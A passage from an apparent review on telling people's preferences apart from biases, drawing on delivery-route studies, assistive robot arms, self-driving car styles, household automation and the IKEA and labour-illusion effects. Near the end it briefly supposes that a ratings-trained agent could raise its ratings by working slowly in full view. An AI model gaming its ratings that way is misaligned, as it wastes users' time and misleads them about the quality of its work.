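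2. It learns which zones tend to follow which. After C-17.3D, C-17.2D, C-17.1D and C-17.1E, for instance, it estimates the probability that C-17.2E comes next. It makes separate estimates for the whole label and for three parts of it (C, 17 and 2E), then averages the four. This helps it deal with labels it has never seen.
3. It chooses the order of the zones on a new route, one zone at a time. For each zone that remains, it adds the probability of going there next to the probabilities of the zones that would follow if the program always picked the likeliest one. Suppose zone C has a probability of 0.5 and the zones after it add 0.3, while zone D has a probability of 0.4 and the zones after it add 0.9. The program picks D, because 1.3 is more than 0.8.
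4. It finds a short path through the stops in each zone. So that the path starts and ends in sensible places, the program includes the last stop of the previous zone, a central point for each later zone and the depot, then removes these extra points.
5. It joins the paths together.

The drivers' behaviour affects only the order of the zones. Within each zone, the program chooses the route only to keep travel short, although a driver's knowledge of a particular street would matter most there.

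Wu and colleagues also noticed that the same zone label can refer to different places. On one route, A-1.2D was at a longitude of about −118, which fits Los Angeles, and on another it was at about −122, which fits Seattle. They tried learning separate patterns for separate locations, but this had little effect on the scores, so they treated zones with the same label as identical. The order in which someone drove through part of Los Angeles could therefore influence a route in Seattle, although the model couldn't have learned from that driver where to park in Seattle.

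### Drivers' knowledge or earlier plans

The winning team, Just Passing Through, points out in *Competing in the Amazon Last Mile Research Challenge* that drivers adjust a computed route instead of building one from scratch. The team members think the large-scale patterns probably came from Amazon's algorithms and the small adjustments from the drivers. If they are right, the successful models mostly recovered the plans Amazon's software had already made, along with the way its warehouses sorted packages.

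Drivers may still have had good reasons to follow the zones. Finding the next package quickly is an advantage that travel time doesn't include. A driver may follow the zones for this reason, out of habit, or because the plan says so, and the route looks the same in each case.

Later work has improved the predictions without settling this question. Scroccaro and colleagues assumed that drivers choose the best route according to their own costs for travelling between zones, and searched for the costs that best explained the past routes. This gave a score of 0.0535. Adding penalties for breaking the patterns in the zone labels improved the score to 0.0302, which would have come second in the contest. They suggest that a higher learned cost between two zones can mean that drivers prefer that link less.

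Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, go further and treat the grouping of zones as decision rules that the drivers follow. Their model learns how much drivers value following each rule. Its predicted routes crossed between large groups of zones 24 to 32% more often than the drivers did when the rules were left out, but the number of crossings was within 4% of the drivers' when they were included. The rules describe how the vans moved, but a model would find the same rules if drivers disliked them and followed them only because the software had planned the route that way.

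Amazon could help settle the question by publishing the routes its software proposed, so that researchers could see what drivers changed. Researchers could also pack the same parcels into bags differently and see whether drivers changed their routes to match. The changes could still reflect bad habits as well as useful knowledge, so researchers would also need to measure how well they worked.

### What deviations cost couriers in Shanghai

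In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) tried to measure this with data on 1.4 million deliveries made by 1,733 couriers in Shanghai over six months. The data came from Cainiao, a large Chinese logistics company. The researchers trained a model to predict the travel time from any stop to any other, then computed the quickest order for the stops on 54,390 routes. They recomputed the quickest order for the remaining stops after each delivery.

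Couriers went to the next stop on the quickest route only 47% of the time. With two stops left, they did so 65% of the time, compared with 50% if they had picked at random. With 14 or more left, they did so less than 30% of the time.

Couriers tended to choose the stop on the quickest route, but distance mattered more. If two stops were otherwise alike, couriers were 1.65 times as likely to choose the one on the quickest route. That advantage disappeared if the stop was 37% further away than the other in both distance and time. The preference for nearby stops was stronger during the evening rush hour and when many packages remained. It also persisted when the researchers redefined the best route as the shortest one, in case couriers were trying to save fuel.

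The model predicted that the median route couriers chose would take 54% longer than the quickest one. In practice, the median route took 51% longer than the model predicted for that same route. If couriers had been avoiding traffic that the model didn't account for, they should have finished faster than predicted. The researchers also found no correlation between how far a route departed from the quickest one and how its actual time compared with its predicted time.

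The table compares couriers who had worked for more than 11 days with those who had worked for 11 days or fewer.

| | More than 11 days | 11 days or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra predicted time on the chosen route, median | 54% | 55% |
| Extra predicted time on the chosen route, average | 83% | 125% |
| Extra predicted time exceeded on the worst 1% of routes | 336% | 759% |
| Actual time beyond the prediction for that route, median | 48% | 72% |

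Inexperienced couriers lost more time on average, largely because of a small number of very bad routes. Their typical choice of route was hardly worse than that of their colleagues. Experience seems to help couriers avoid very bad routes and complete a given route faster, but it does little to change the ordinary detour. That detour could still be a mistake, even though mistakes should fade with experience, because 11 days is not long and couriers may never try the quicker order.

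### How far to trust the estimates

The study is observational, and the researchers don't know what navigation tools the couriers used or what routes those tools suggested. "Deviation" means departing from a route the researchers computed themselves, perhaps years after the delivery. They also had no information about the customers or the packages, so a courier who passed an office at lunchtime and returned when someone was there to sign for a parcel would seem to have wasted time. The researchers left out all routes with 20 or more stops because the quickest order took too long to compute, so the results may not apply to an Amazon driver with 148 stops.

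Another problem is that no courier drove the computed routes. Several stops can be visited in a huge number of orders, and the order with the lowest predicted time is likely to be one whose time the model underestimated. The model also underestimated the times of most routes that couriers did drive. So 54% is probably too high an estimate of the time couriers could have saved, although model errors seem unlikely to explain all of it.

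Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul interpret the couriers' choices as a preference for "quick wins". They cite research finding that people value completing tasks, and suggest that finishing nearby deliveries may give couriers a sense of accomplishment. If so, the couriers may have a tacit preference about how their workday feels. Someone with 15 parcels left may have a better day if they can deliver three in the next ten minutes, even if they get home later. The travel times also fit another explanation, that couriers prefer the nearest stop because working out the whole route is hard. In that case, they might gladly let an agent do it for them.

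An agent that works for a driver would need to know whether leaving the computed path reflects a preference or a bias. The driver's employer has less reason to care, because it loses the same time either way.

### People who travel for themselves

People on their own journeys have no warehouse to organize their stops, but software may still influence their routes. The largest study of such journeys, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), mentioned earlier, measured how often a predicted route exactly matched the one a traveller took. Among drivers worldwide, the route with the shortest predicted time matched on 39% of trips. Adding penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 43%, and a reward function learned through inverse reinforcement learning raised it to 50%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in a smaller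 set of cities, the version with penalties matched on 45% of trips and the learned reward function on 56%.

As in Amazon's contest, a route counts as good if it matches what people did. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of the "preferences" the model learned may reflect directions from earlier software.

A learned reward can be useful without describing anything people like. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The software therefore recommended a long, narrow detour, while drivers went through the gate. The model corrected the route by giving that stretch of road a large positive reward. An agent that took this reward literally would conclude that drivers enjoy that stretch of road.

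Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want, even though they tried to remove poor routes from the data by excluding trips that contained loops or were unusually long. This probably removed many mistakes, but it could also have removed trips by people who were driving around for pleasure. They have not yet applied the method to walking or cycling, where the surroundings may matter more.

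In 2021, Bongiorno, Ratti and colleagues described the closest parallel in walkers to the Shanghai result. Walkers use a mental shortcut, favouring streets that point towards their destination, much as couriers favour the nearest stop. In both cases people seem to choose what looks best from where they are, which makes the whole journey longer. Researchers can easily measure the extra distance, but they can't tell from it whether the walker misjudged the route or wanted to see the river.

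Researchers can make progress by measuring how pleasant a street is separately from the routes people choose. In *The Shortest Path to Happiness* (2014), Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello used votes from more than 3,300 people on which of two London street scenes looked more beautiful, quiet or happy. They then searched for routes through highly rated places. These routes took only a few minutes longer than the shortest ones, and people perceived them as more pleasant. More recent work, such as the 2025 study of heat and walking, has mostly gone back to inferring such values from the routes people choose.

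Separate ratings would give an agent better evidence about the walker in the park. If the park scored highly and the detour passed through its most attractive part, it would be more plausible that the walker chose the detour because they like the park. But ratings describe what most people think of a place, and someone can agree that a park is beautiful while walking through it only because they think it is quicker. The agent also couldn't tell from the ratings how many extra minutes this walker would spend to go through the park.

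Timing both routes would let the agent correct a walker who is wrong about which is faster, but a walker who likes the park may already know that the road is faster. Outcome data can reveal an error only about a goal that someone has already measured, such as travel time. The timings show how many minutes the park route adds, but the agent would still need to find out whether the walker thinks the park is worth the extra time.

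## Robot arms and self-driving cars: letting people try both ways

The agent could find out by having the walker take each route for a week and then asking which one they want to keep. Someone who has walked both ways can compare them without saying what they like about either. The test assumes that people judge an option more accurately once they have experienced it. Researchers have tried versions of it with self-driving cars and with robot arms for people who can't use their own.

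### Less effort but no more satisfaction

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robot arm. Each person practised for one to two hours a week over three weeks. According to an earlier report on the same study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, participants had been injured 17 years earlier on average, and most could not pick up any of the six test objects unaided.

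The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group steered the gripper manually, with separate commands for each direction and rotation. The other clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm moved to it and grasped it. As a measure of satisfaction, the researchers had participants rate the arm's effect on their lives from −3 to +3 at the end.

| | Manual control | Autonomous control |
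|---|---|---|
| Effort | More commands, though fewer with practice | Significantly fewer commands |
| Time per task | Slower overall, comparable by the end | Faster overall, comparable by the end |
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.19 | 2.00 |

An agent that optimized only for fewer commands and less time would have given everyone the autonomous arm. But the people who used it were no more satisfied, and in exit interviews participants said they liked being in charge when they steered the arm manually.

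Satisfaction was also more closely tied to performance in the autonomous group. The correlation between the number of clicks people needed and their satisfaction was −0.9 in that group, but only −0.3 in the manual group. People seem to have been more forgiving of their own mistakes than of the robot's. When the autonomous arm worked at its best, the two groups were about equally satisfied.

The 0.19-point gap is small, and the 2010 report gives no significance test for it. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, by Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, later cited the study as finding significantly higher satisfaction with manual control, which is more than those figures support. The safer conclusion is that saving effort did not make people noticeably more satisfied.

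### Eating alone and in company

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues let ten people with limited mobility try several versions of a robot that fed them fruit with a fork. In the version with the least autonomy, the user decided how the fork should spear the food, when it should approach and at what angle it should reach their mouth. In other versions the robot took over one of these decisions, and in some trials the researchers deliberately had it make a mistake.

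People found the least autonomous version more work than a fully autonomous one they had used earlier. But their ratings of control over the meal and willingness to use the robot every day did not differ significantly between the versions in which they made all the decisions and those in which the robot made one. This is weak evidence, because ten people are too few to reveal a modest preference and handing over a single decision saved little effort. Even in the least autonomous version, the robot did most of the work. One participant said eating a piece of fruit by steering an arm himself would take about 45 minutes. Trials with this robot averaged a minute and a half.

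The same people also ate alone and with a caregiver, using the fully autonomous version. They preferred voice commands when alone, but in company they rated a web page on a tablet higher on most questions. One participant found that voice commands interrupted the conversation, although another liked being able to tell the robot what he wanted and carry on talking. An agent that had only seen them eat alone would probably have chosen the wrong controls for meals with others. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes later trials in homes, offices and cafeterias, but says it is still an open problem to build a robot that suits both the individual and the people they are eating with.

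### Other reasons to prefer manual control

Kim and colleagues' participants may have valued being in control, which would be an unstated preference about the experience itself that counting clicks could not capture. But the results have at least four other explanations.

Nobody in the study used both modes, so a few generous raters in the manual group could have produced the difference. A crossover design would remove this problem by having each person use both modes, in random order, and then choose one to keep. Goldau and colleagues, who tested 24 wheelchair users, explain that researchers often avoid this design because participants tire at different rates and some can operate only certain devices. Spreading the sessions over several days would help with fatigue. *SAPS* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind for one expert user with quadriplegia, who did as well or better when sharing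 control with a trained robot model. The user still preferred to steer alone and reported that steering alone was less work on the physical robot. One expert's preference proves little about other people, but it can't come from a difference between groups.

The robot's errors are another possible cause. *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients* (Kim, 2009) suggested that the autonomous mode was slower and less convenient than users had expected. To test whether errors matter, researchers could have a hidden operator control the "autonomous" arm so that it never failed, then add errors at a known rate. If people still preferred to steer when the arm made no errors, errors could not be the reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did part of this by deliberately adding errors. Ratings tended to be lower after an error, but not significantly.

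People may also be uneasy with an assistant they don't yet understand. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people who operated two robot arms without help at first reported a lower workload than people who had help, perhaps because those with help couldn't tell when control was shifting. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) asked 25 people which of several interfaces they preferred for two tasks. 88% chose versions with visual or auditory feedback, 4 to 8% chose assistance without feedback, and 4 to 8% chose to steer alone. Some people who seem to want manual control may therefore just want to know what the robot is doing. Researchers could tell these two preferences apart by adding feedback to the autonomous mode and collecting ratings over months of use, whereas Kim and colleagues measured satisfaction only once, at the end.

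Finally, the manual group had just learned a difficult skill, and pride in it may have raised their ratings. Their self-esteem scores were lower than the other group's, which is slight evidence against this. A better test would repeat the ratings once steering had become routine, or give the autonomous group an equally demanding skill to master. Pride would still benefit the user, so an agent that took the task away would remove something of value, though an agent would be wrong to assume that the pride lasts for years.

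### Feeling in control and wanting control

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured it while 24 people steered a robot arm with a joystick. A computer blended each person's command with its own:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

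At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot chooses the direction, though the arm moves only while the person is using the joystick. As α rose, the arm took a shorter path but people felt less in control.

The researchers then let participants set α themselves with a dial. In 54% of 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5, where the dial had started, so many people may have left it alone. The average was near 1 (full help) in 20% of trials and at 0 (no help) in only 5%. Although more help made people feel less in control, they chose nearly full help about four times as often as none. Feeling less in control is therefore poor evidence that someone wants less help.

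In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split. Thirty healthy adults, working in pairs, used brain signals and other inputs to make robots serve a meal in a simulated kitchen. Everyone tried three levels of autonomy in random order. With assisted teleoperation, they steered the robot by looking at parts of the screen. With shared autonomy, they picked destinations and objects by eye and actions by brain signal. With full automation, they only chose the food and drink.

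| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals served correctly | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time to finish | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

Participants rated full automation easiest to use and generally preferred it, though they wanted more feedback and a way to step in. They tended to feel less in control with it than with shared autonomy, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The modes also differed in input method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. Full automation used brain signals to select the food, and the decoder correctly distinguished two imagined movements only 59% of the time. People who need such a robot every day may also care more about control than healthy volunteers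 do.

Users of a prosthesis in *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026) also rated an autonomous mode relatively highly, even though it was less accurate, because it saved them effort. So people do not reliably prefer control to convenience, and an agent would have to find out what each user prefers for each task.

An agent may be able to work alone and still preserve some of the user's sense of control. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to rate descriptions of household robots. On a five-point scale, their model predicts a sense of agency of 3.4 for a robot the user steers, 2.5 for one that works alone after the user has taught it, and 1.5 for one that works alone as its manufacturer programmed it. By these predictions, teaching the robot preserves about half of the sense of agency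 people would otherwise lose, though participants only read about the robots and did not use them.

*Control Without Control* (2026) proposes that autonomous robots could make people feel in control by responding to their natural behaviour, without giving them any explicit controls. This would satisfy someone who values the feeling, but someone who values making the decisions would lose the chance to do so and still give the robot good ratings.

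### The car people thought drove like them

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether passengers in a self-driving car, who give up control altogether, prefer a car that copies their own driving. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. At a later session they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one, which kept larger distances from other cars. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that people wouldn't recognise their own driving by its quirks.

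Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one of the four driving tasks. Yet in each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, while 46 to 67% failed to identify their own. One participant complained that a car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably", although it was copying that participant's own driving.

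An agent that inferred a reward function from how these people drove would often have given them a ride they liked less. A request for a car that "drives like me" could also have misled it, because the driving they had in mind differed from how they actually drove.

This doesn't show that their own driving was a mistake. They may enjoy speed when they drive and dislike it as passengers, in which case both preferences are real. Or they may want to drive defensively and not notice that they don't, which would make their driving a bias. Researchers could show people recordings of their own driving, tell them it is theirs, and see whether they then drive differently. Participants also rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so they may have said that a style resembled theirs because they liked it.

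The preference for caution was clear in only two of the four tasks, and in one task people on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. The simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the braking. They also had only four styles to choose from, which might not have included the one they wanted most.

Sharing control with the car might suit some drivers better than being a passenger. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared a car that shares control continuously, through forces on the steering wheel, with one that trades control back and forth with the driver. Participants, especially those who preferred to be autonomous, said continuous sharing gave them a greater sense of control.

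### What a trial reveals and how long it needs

Trying both options can correct beliefs that the person never thought to question. A walker who misjudges the road will discover after a few mornings that it takes 12 minutes and will probably keep using it, while one who likes the park will miss it and go back. The agent can tell them apart without knowing that parks matter to anyone. Past behaviour can't provide this evidence if the person has never tried the alternative, and in a survey they can only imagine it. Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Want a Ride?* that attitudes towards autonomous driving didn't predict when 12 people intervened in an autonomous car or where they looked, although a study this small could have missed a moderate link.

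The walker also has little to lose from a trial. For a walker who likes the park, ten trips by road would be as bad as ten extra minutes of walking, while one who misjudges the road would save five minutes on every later trip.

But a short trial can favour either option. Kim and colleagues' manual group was still getting faster over the three weeks, so a one-day trial would have made steering look worse than it became. People may also enjoy steering an arm to a juice bottle for the first few weeks but find it tedious after a few years. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, people whose assistance adapted to them felt more in control but were slightly less satisfied than people with simpler assistance. The researchers' explanation was that the session was too short for the system to learn each person's preferences. Longer trials would test that explanation, but *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control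 for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that few robots of this kind have reached homes for repeated use, and that much of the research takes place in laboratories, where failures have minor consequences.

The walker's first week on the road could be rainy, or the road could feel unpleasant only because it is new. An agent could reduce these problems by switching between the routes at random over several weeks and repeating the trial in another season. The agent would still learn little about the walker who loses track of time among the trees. The park would feel shorter however often they tried both routes, and they would keep choosing it unless they also looked at a clock.

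## Household chores: refusing help and valuing effort

A trial works only if someone agrees to it, and some people refuse help without trying it. Robots can vacuum floors and mow lawns, and cooking machines can prepare a whole dish. An agent would count the time saved as a benefit, but some people still do these chores by hand. They may get something out of the work, or they may be wrong about the machine or about what they would do with the time. Researchers who study such refusals mostly ask people what the work means to them and compare the answers with the products they prefer. This method assumes people can tell when a chore matters to them, even if they can't say why.

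### People who find manual work meaningful

In *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products*, de Bellis, Johar and Poletti (2023) built a six-question scale to measure how much meaning people get from working with their hands. Two questions are about whether manual tasks have a purpose, two about whether they are significant, and two about whether they give the person a sense of coherence. People answer each from 1 to 7, and the average is their score for the "meaning of manual labour".

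None of the questions is about pleasure. Earlier research had suggested that cleaning and cooking can add meaning to people's lives without making them happy. The researchers also interviewed 30 people in Asia, Europe and North America, and found that manual tasks could take people's minds off heavy thoughts. An agent that measured only clean floors and minutes saved would miss these benefits.

A survey asked 1,004 people in Switzerland how much they agreed that manual tasks such as cooking and cleaning are meaningful. They also rated how much they would like to win each of eight products, an autonomous and a conventional version of four kinds of device. Three participants won a product they had rated highly, which gave people some reason to answer honestly. Each extra point of agreement lowered the preference for autonomous products over conventional ones by 0.09 points. The effect is small.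 Going from the bottom of the agreement scale to the top would shift the preference by about half a point, and agreement explained only 1% of the variation between people.

De Bellis and colleagues also surveyed more than 8,000 customers who had bought a cooking machine. Their average score for meaning was 4.29, compared with 4.69 in the general population. People who find chores meaningful may avoid buying the machines, but owning one may also make cooking by hand seem less meaningful.

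### Full and partial automation

To test the direction of causation, the researchers tried to change how meaningful people found manual work. They asked 728 North Americans to write about a past manual task that had been meaningful to them or one that had not. The first group averaged 5.75 on the six-question scale, and the second averaged 4.59. In what looked like a separate study, participants then read about a device for cleaning floors or mowing lawns and rated it from 1 to 7. A later experiment with 405 people used the same writing task, followed by descriptions of machines that did all or part of the cooking and washing-up.

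| Product | Wrote about a meaningful task | Wrote about one that was not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning or mowing: fully autonomous | 5.01 | 5.56 | −0.55 |
| Cleaning or mowing: partly autonomous | 4.82 | 5.22 | −0.40 |
| Cleaning or mowing: manual | 3.84 | 3.87 | −0.03 |
| Cleaning or mowing: manual but "highly innovative" | 4.26 | 3.55 | +0.71 |
| Cooking or dishes: does everything | 4.49 | 4.99 | −0.50 |
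| Cooking or dishes: does part of the job | 4.16 | 3.98 | +0.18 |

De Bellis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work each machine leaves for the person. People with an ordinary dishwasher still have to clear the table, rinse the dishes and put them away, so they keep some of the work they find meaningful, whereas a machine that does all of this leaves them none. The result for the innovative manual device also suggests that these people weren't hostile to new technology in general.

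The later experiment supports this explanation better than the earlier one does. In the earlier experiment, the drop for the partly autonomous device (0.40) was close to the drop for the fully autonomous one (0.55). Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but that doesn't show the two differ. In the later experiment, ratings fell for full automation and rose slightly for partial automation, and the difference between those changes was only just significant (p = 0.042).

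In both experiments, people who had written about a meaningful task still gave the fully autonomous machine a higher average rating than any alternative. They liked it less than other participants did, but most of them probably wouldn't have refused it.

If the explanation is right, an agent could learn why a user refuses help by offering to vacuum only the bedrooms. A user who accepts this but turns down full cleaning probably values doing some of the work, while one who thinks the robot cleans badly would likely turn down both offers.

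### Wanting credit for the result

A person may also refuse help because they want the result to be their own. *Man Versus Machine* (Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni, 2018) reports six studies of activities that people treat as part of who they are, such as baking or cycling.

In one study, 305 people imagined borrowing a fishing rod. Some had first read that fishing was an important part of who they were, although they weren't good at it. Everyone chose between an ordinary rod and one that hooked the fish automatically. Participants generally thought the automatic rod would catch more fish, and the two groups didn't differ on this. But 45% of the people with a fishing identity chose it, compared with 61% of the others. An agent that optimized only for the number of fish caught would have given everyone the automatic rod.

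Leung and colleagues attribute the gap to a desire for credit, because people with the fishing identity cared more about catching fish through their own skill. They estimate the part of the effect that ran through credit at −0.30 (95% confidence interval −0.60 to −0.10) and the part that ran through enjoyment at −0.32 (−0.72 to 0.02). The estimates are almost the same size, but the interval for enjoyment includes zero. The study therefore gives good evidence that credit matters, but it doesn't settle whether enjoyment does too.

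Other results suggest that people object only to machines that replace skills they are proud of. People who imagined being keen bakers were much less willing than others to borrow a machine that baked the whole loaf (0.12 versus 1.52 on a scale from −3 to 3). The two groups were about equally willing to borrow one that only kneaded the dough (1.08 versus 1.25).

The reason for an activity also affects whether people accept help with it. Among people who imagined being keen cyclists, 80% accepted a free battery to help with pedalling when the bicycle was for commuting, but only 57% did when it was for weekend rides. An agent that had learned a person's preferences from their commuting bicycle would have been more likely to fit an unwanted battery on their weekend one.

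Most of these choices were hypothetical, but one study examined real ones. Among 150 Americans who had chosen a new car and could drive a manual, the odds of owning a manual rose by a factor of about 1.3 with each extra point on a seven-point scale of how strongly they identified as drivers. This held after the researchers adjusted for driving skill and for beliefs about which gearbox was better. People who thought manual gearboxes performed better or broke down less were also more likely to own one. The same purchase can therefore reflect both a preference and a belief that may be wrong.

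Finding manual work meaningful is related to identity but distinct from it, and De Bellis and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.48 between the two. Participants said cooking defined them more than washing up did, but writing about a meaningful task lowered their ratings of the fully autonomous machines by similar amounts for both chores.

### Whether the reminder corrected a mistake

De Bellis and colleagues also looked for a way to overcome the resistance. They asked 698 people to divide 100 points between manual and cognitive tasks according to how much meaning each gave them. About two weeks later, they had the same people choose between a robot vacuum cleaner and an ordinary one. About half saw an extra line in the robot's description about gaining time for "more meaningful tasks and pursuits than cleaning".

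Without that line, every 10 extra points someone gave manual tasks lowered their chance of choosing the robot by about 4.7 percentage points. With it, the points made no detectable difference. For someone who had given manual tasks 60 points, the published estimates imply that the line raised the chance of choosing the robot by about 14 percentage points.

*Meaning in the Age of Autonomy*, Columbia Business School's summary of the research, treats the refusals as an oversight. It argues that people who value manual work focus on what they would lose and ignore what else they could do with the time. The researchers' own theory is closer to substitution, in which different sources of meaning can make up for one another. Someone thinking about their family, for example, has less need to find meaning in cleaning the floor.

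Both could be true of the same person. Suppose an hour of vacuuming is worth 3 to someone, an hour with friends is worth 5 and an hour of television is worth 1. If they turned the robot down because they never thought of seeing friends, the refusal was a mistake that left them 2 worse off, but they still valued vacuuming. If they buy the robot and then watch television, they are 2 worse off than if they had vacuumed. An agent that treated the liking for vacuuming as the bias would not count that loss.

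So the answer depends partly on how people use the time they save, which the researchers did not measure. In the Swiss survey, 68% of people expected autonomous products to save them time. From a list of ways to use that time, 74% of this group picked leisure, 64% relaxation, 55% family, 46% friends, 21% television and 17% work. These are expectations, and people may spend the time differently once they have it.

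The extra line may also have been persuasion. Allcott and Taubinsky told light bulb buyers about a cost they could check, but this line presented other activities as more meaningful than cleaning, a judgment people had to make for themselves. It also drew attention to one side of the choice, as the writing task had to the other. Recalling a meaningful chore made people like the robots less, and reading about saved time made some people more likely to choose one. Neither result shows which frame of mind is the better guide to what people want.

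A fairer test would tell people how many hours they would save, ask what they get from cleaning and what they would do instead, let them choose, and then follow up months later. In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) followed nine households for six months to see how they used a robot vacuum and how their routines and opinions changed. A similar study could also record what people did with the time saved and whether they missed vacuuming.

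The researchers who developed the scale accept in The Conversation that some people may find less meaning in life overall if they use autonomous products, and may not be the right customers for them. In that case, the reminder would harm those people by persuading them to use the products.

### Other reasons for refusing

In the Swiss survey, people who found chores more meaningful agreed more with all ten listed complaints about the machines. The correlation was 0.21 for the complaint that people can do the job at least as well themselves, 0.20 for fear of unlearning the task, 0.17 for finding the products creepy and 0.15 for missing the fun of the task. Missing the fun is the complaint closest to a tacit experiential preference, and it had one of the weaker correlations.

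Distrust can also follow a mistake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it still does better than humans. Someone who once watched a robot vacuum drag a sock around the kitchen may refuse to use one for that reason. This is a bias if the robot cleans better than they do and a clean floor is all they want. But a person who likes vacuuming might also tell the story about the sock, because it is easier to explain than liking the chore.

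An agent that wanted more than the user's own explanation could change one thing at a time.

| Possible reason for refusing | What to change | Response that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The work is meaningful | How much of the job the robot leaves | Accepts partial help but refuses full help, however well the robot cleans |
| The person wants credit | The occasion | Accepts a cooking machine on a busy weeknight but not when guests are coming |
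| They saw the robot fail | Show its record next to their own | Accepts once they see that it makes fewer mistakes |
| They think they do the job better | Have them judge two floors without knowing who cleaned which | Accepts after preferring the robot's floor |
| They fear losing the skill | Schedule regular practice by hand | Accepts on that condition |
| They overlooked other uses of the time | State the hours saved, without saying what to do with them | Accepts, and is still glad months later |

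These tests can find a reason more easily than they can rule one out. Someone who saw the robot fail and also likes the work would keep refusing after seeing its record, so continued refusal doesn't rule out the failure as a reason. It doesn't prove that they like the work either, since the cause may be something the agent hasn't considered, such as the noise.

### Whether valuing effort is itself a mistake

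People may overrate something simply because they worked on it, but the discussion so far has treated the value they place on their own work as something an agent should respect. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) had some students assemble a plain storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. Everyone could then bid real money for the box. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents, although the boxes were identical and left no room for personal touches.

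In another experiment, people folded a frog or a crane from origami paper. They bid an average of 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid 5 cents for it. Frogs and cranes made by experts attracted bids of 27 cents.

Someone might bid 23 cents for a crooked frog because they are fond of it, or because they think it is a good frog. To find out which, the researchers had 14 more students fold cranes, bid on them and guess what an average student would bid. On average, they bid 19 cents and guessed 21. If other people would have paid about 5 cents, as in the main experiment, these students greatly overestimated how much others valued their work.

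The group was small, though, and the makers' false belief about other people's bids may not have caused their own. A more direct test would tell the makers that others had offered 5 cents and let them bid again. If their bids fell to 5 cents, the false belief was responsible. If their bids stayed near 23 cents, the makers were fond of what they had made, and no fact about the frog would show that they were wrong.

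An experiment with small Lego sets helps separate this fondness from the fun of building. People who had built a set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's set. When people built a set and then took it apart, the difference was no longer significant. Both groups had built a set, so enjoying the process can't be the whole explanation, and having a finished object seems to matter.

These results don't show that people are better off assembling their own furniture. The people who built the storage boxes did not choose to build them, and the extra 30 cents they bid would pay for very little of anyone's time. A person can be proud of a bookcase and still wish that someone else had put it together. Some people may also come to value the work only after finishing it, in which case a user who has never assembled anything has no such preference for an agent to find.

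People also value effort that isn't their own. In *The Labor Illusion*, five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites showed that people could prefer a site that made them wait while it displayed its work to one that gave the same results at once (Buell and Norton, 2011). The researchers, quoted in the blog post *Do we prefer websites that take longer to load?*, explain that some people searching for a flight saw an ordinary progress bar while others saw each airline being checked. The second version got higher ratings, even with waits of up to a minute. Buell and Norton found that visible effort made people feel the service had done something for them, so they valued it more.

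Since the results were the same, anyone who preferred the slow site because they thought it had searched more thoroughly was mistaken. But some people may have found the list of airlines more interesting to watch than a progress bar. Researchers could separate these groups by telling everyone that both sites find the same flights and that the delay is artificial. People should then stop believing that the slow site searched better, and probably stop feeling grateful for it, but some could still like watching the list.

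The distinction matters for an agent that learns from its users' ratings, because the agent could raise its ratings by working slowly in full view. That would waste the time of users who preferred to see the work only because they thought it meant better results.

### What people say they would delegate

If people value doing things themselves, that should affect which tasks they want to hand over to AI agents. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from recipes and travel booking to emotional support. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, giving 2,601 ratings.

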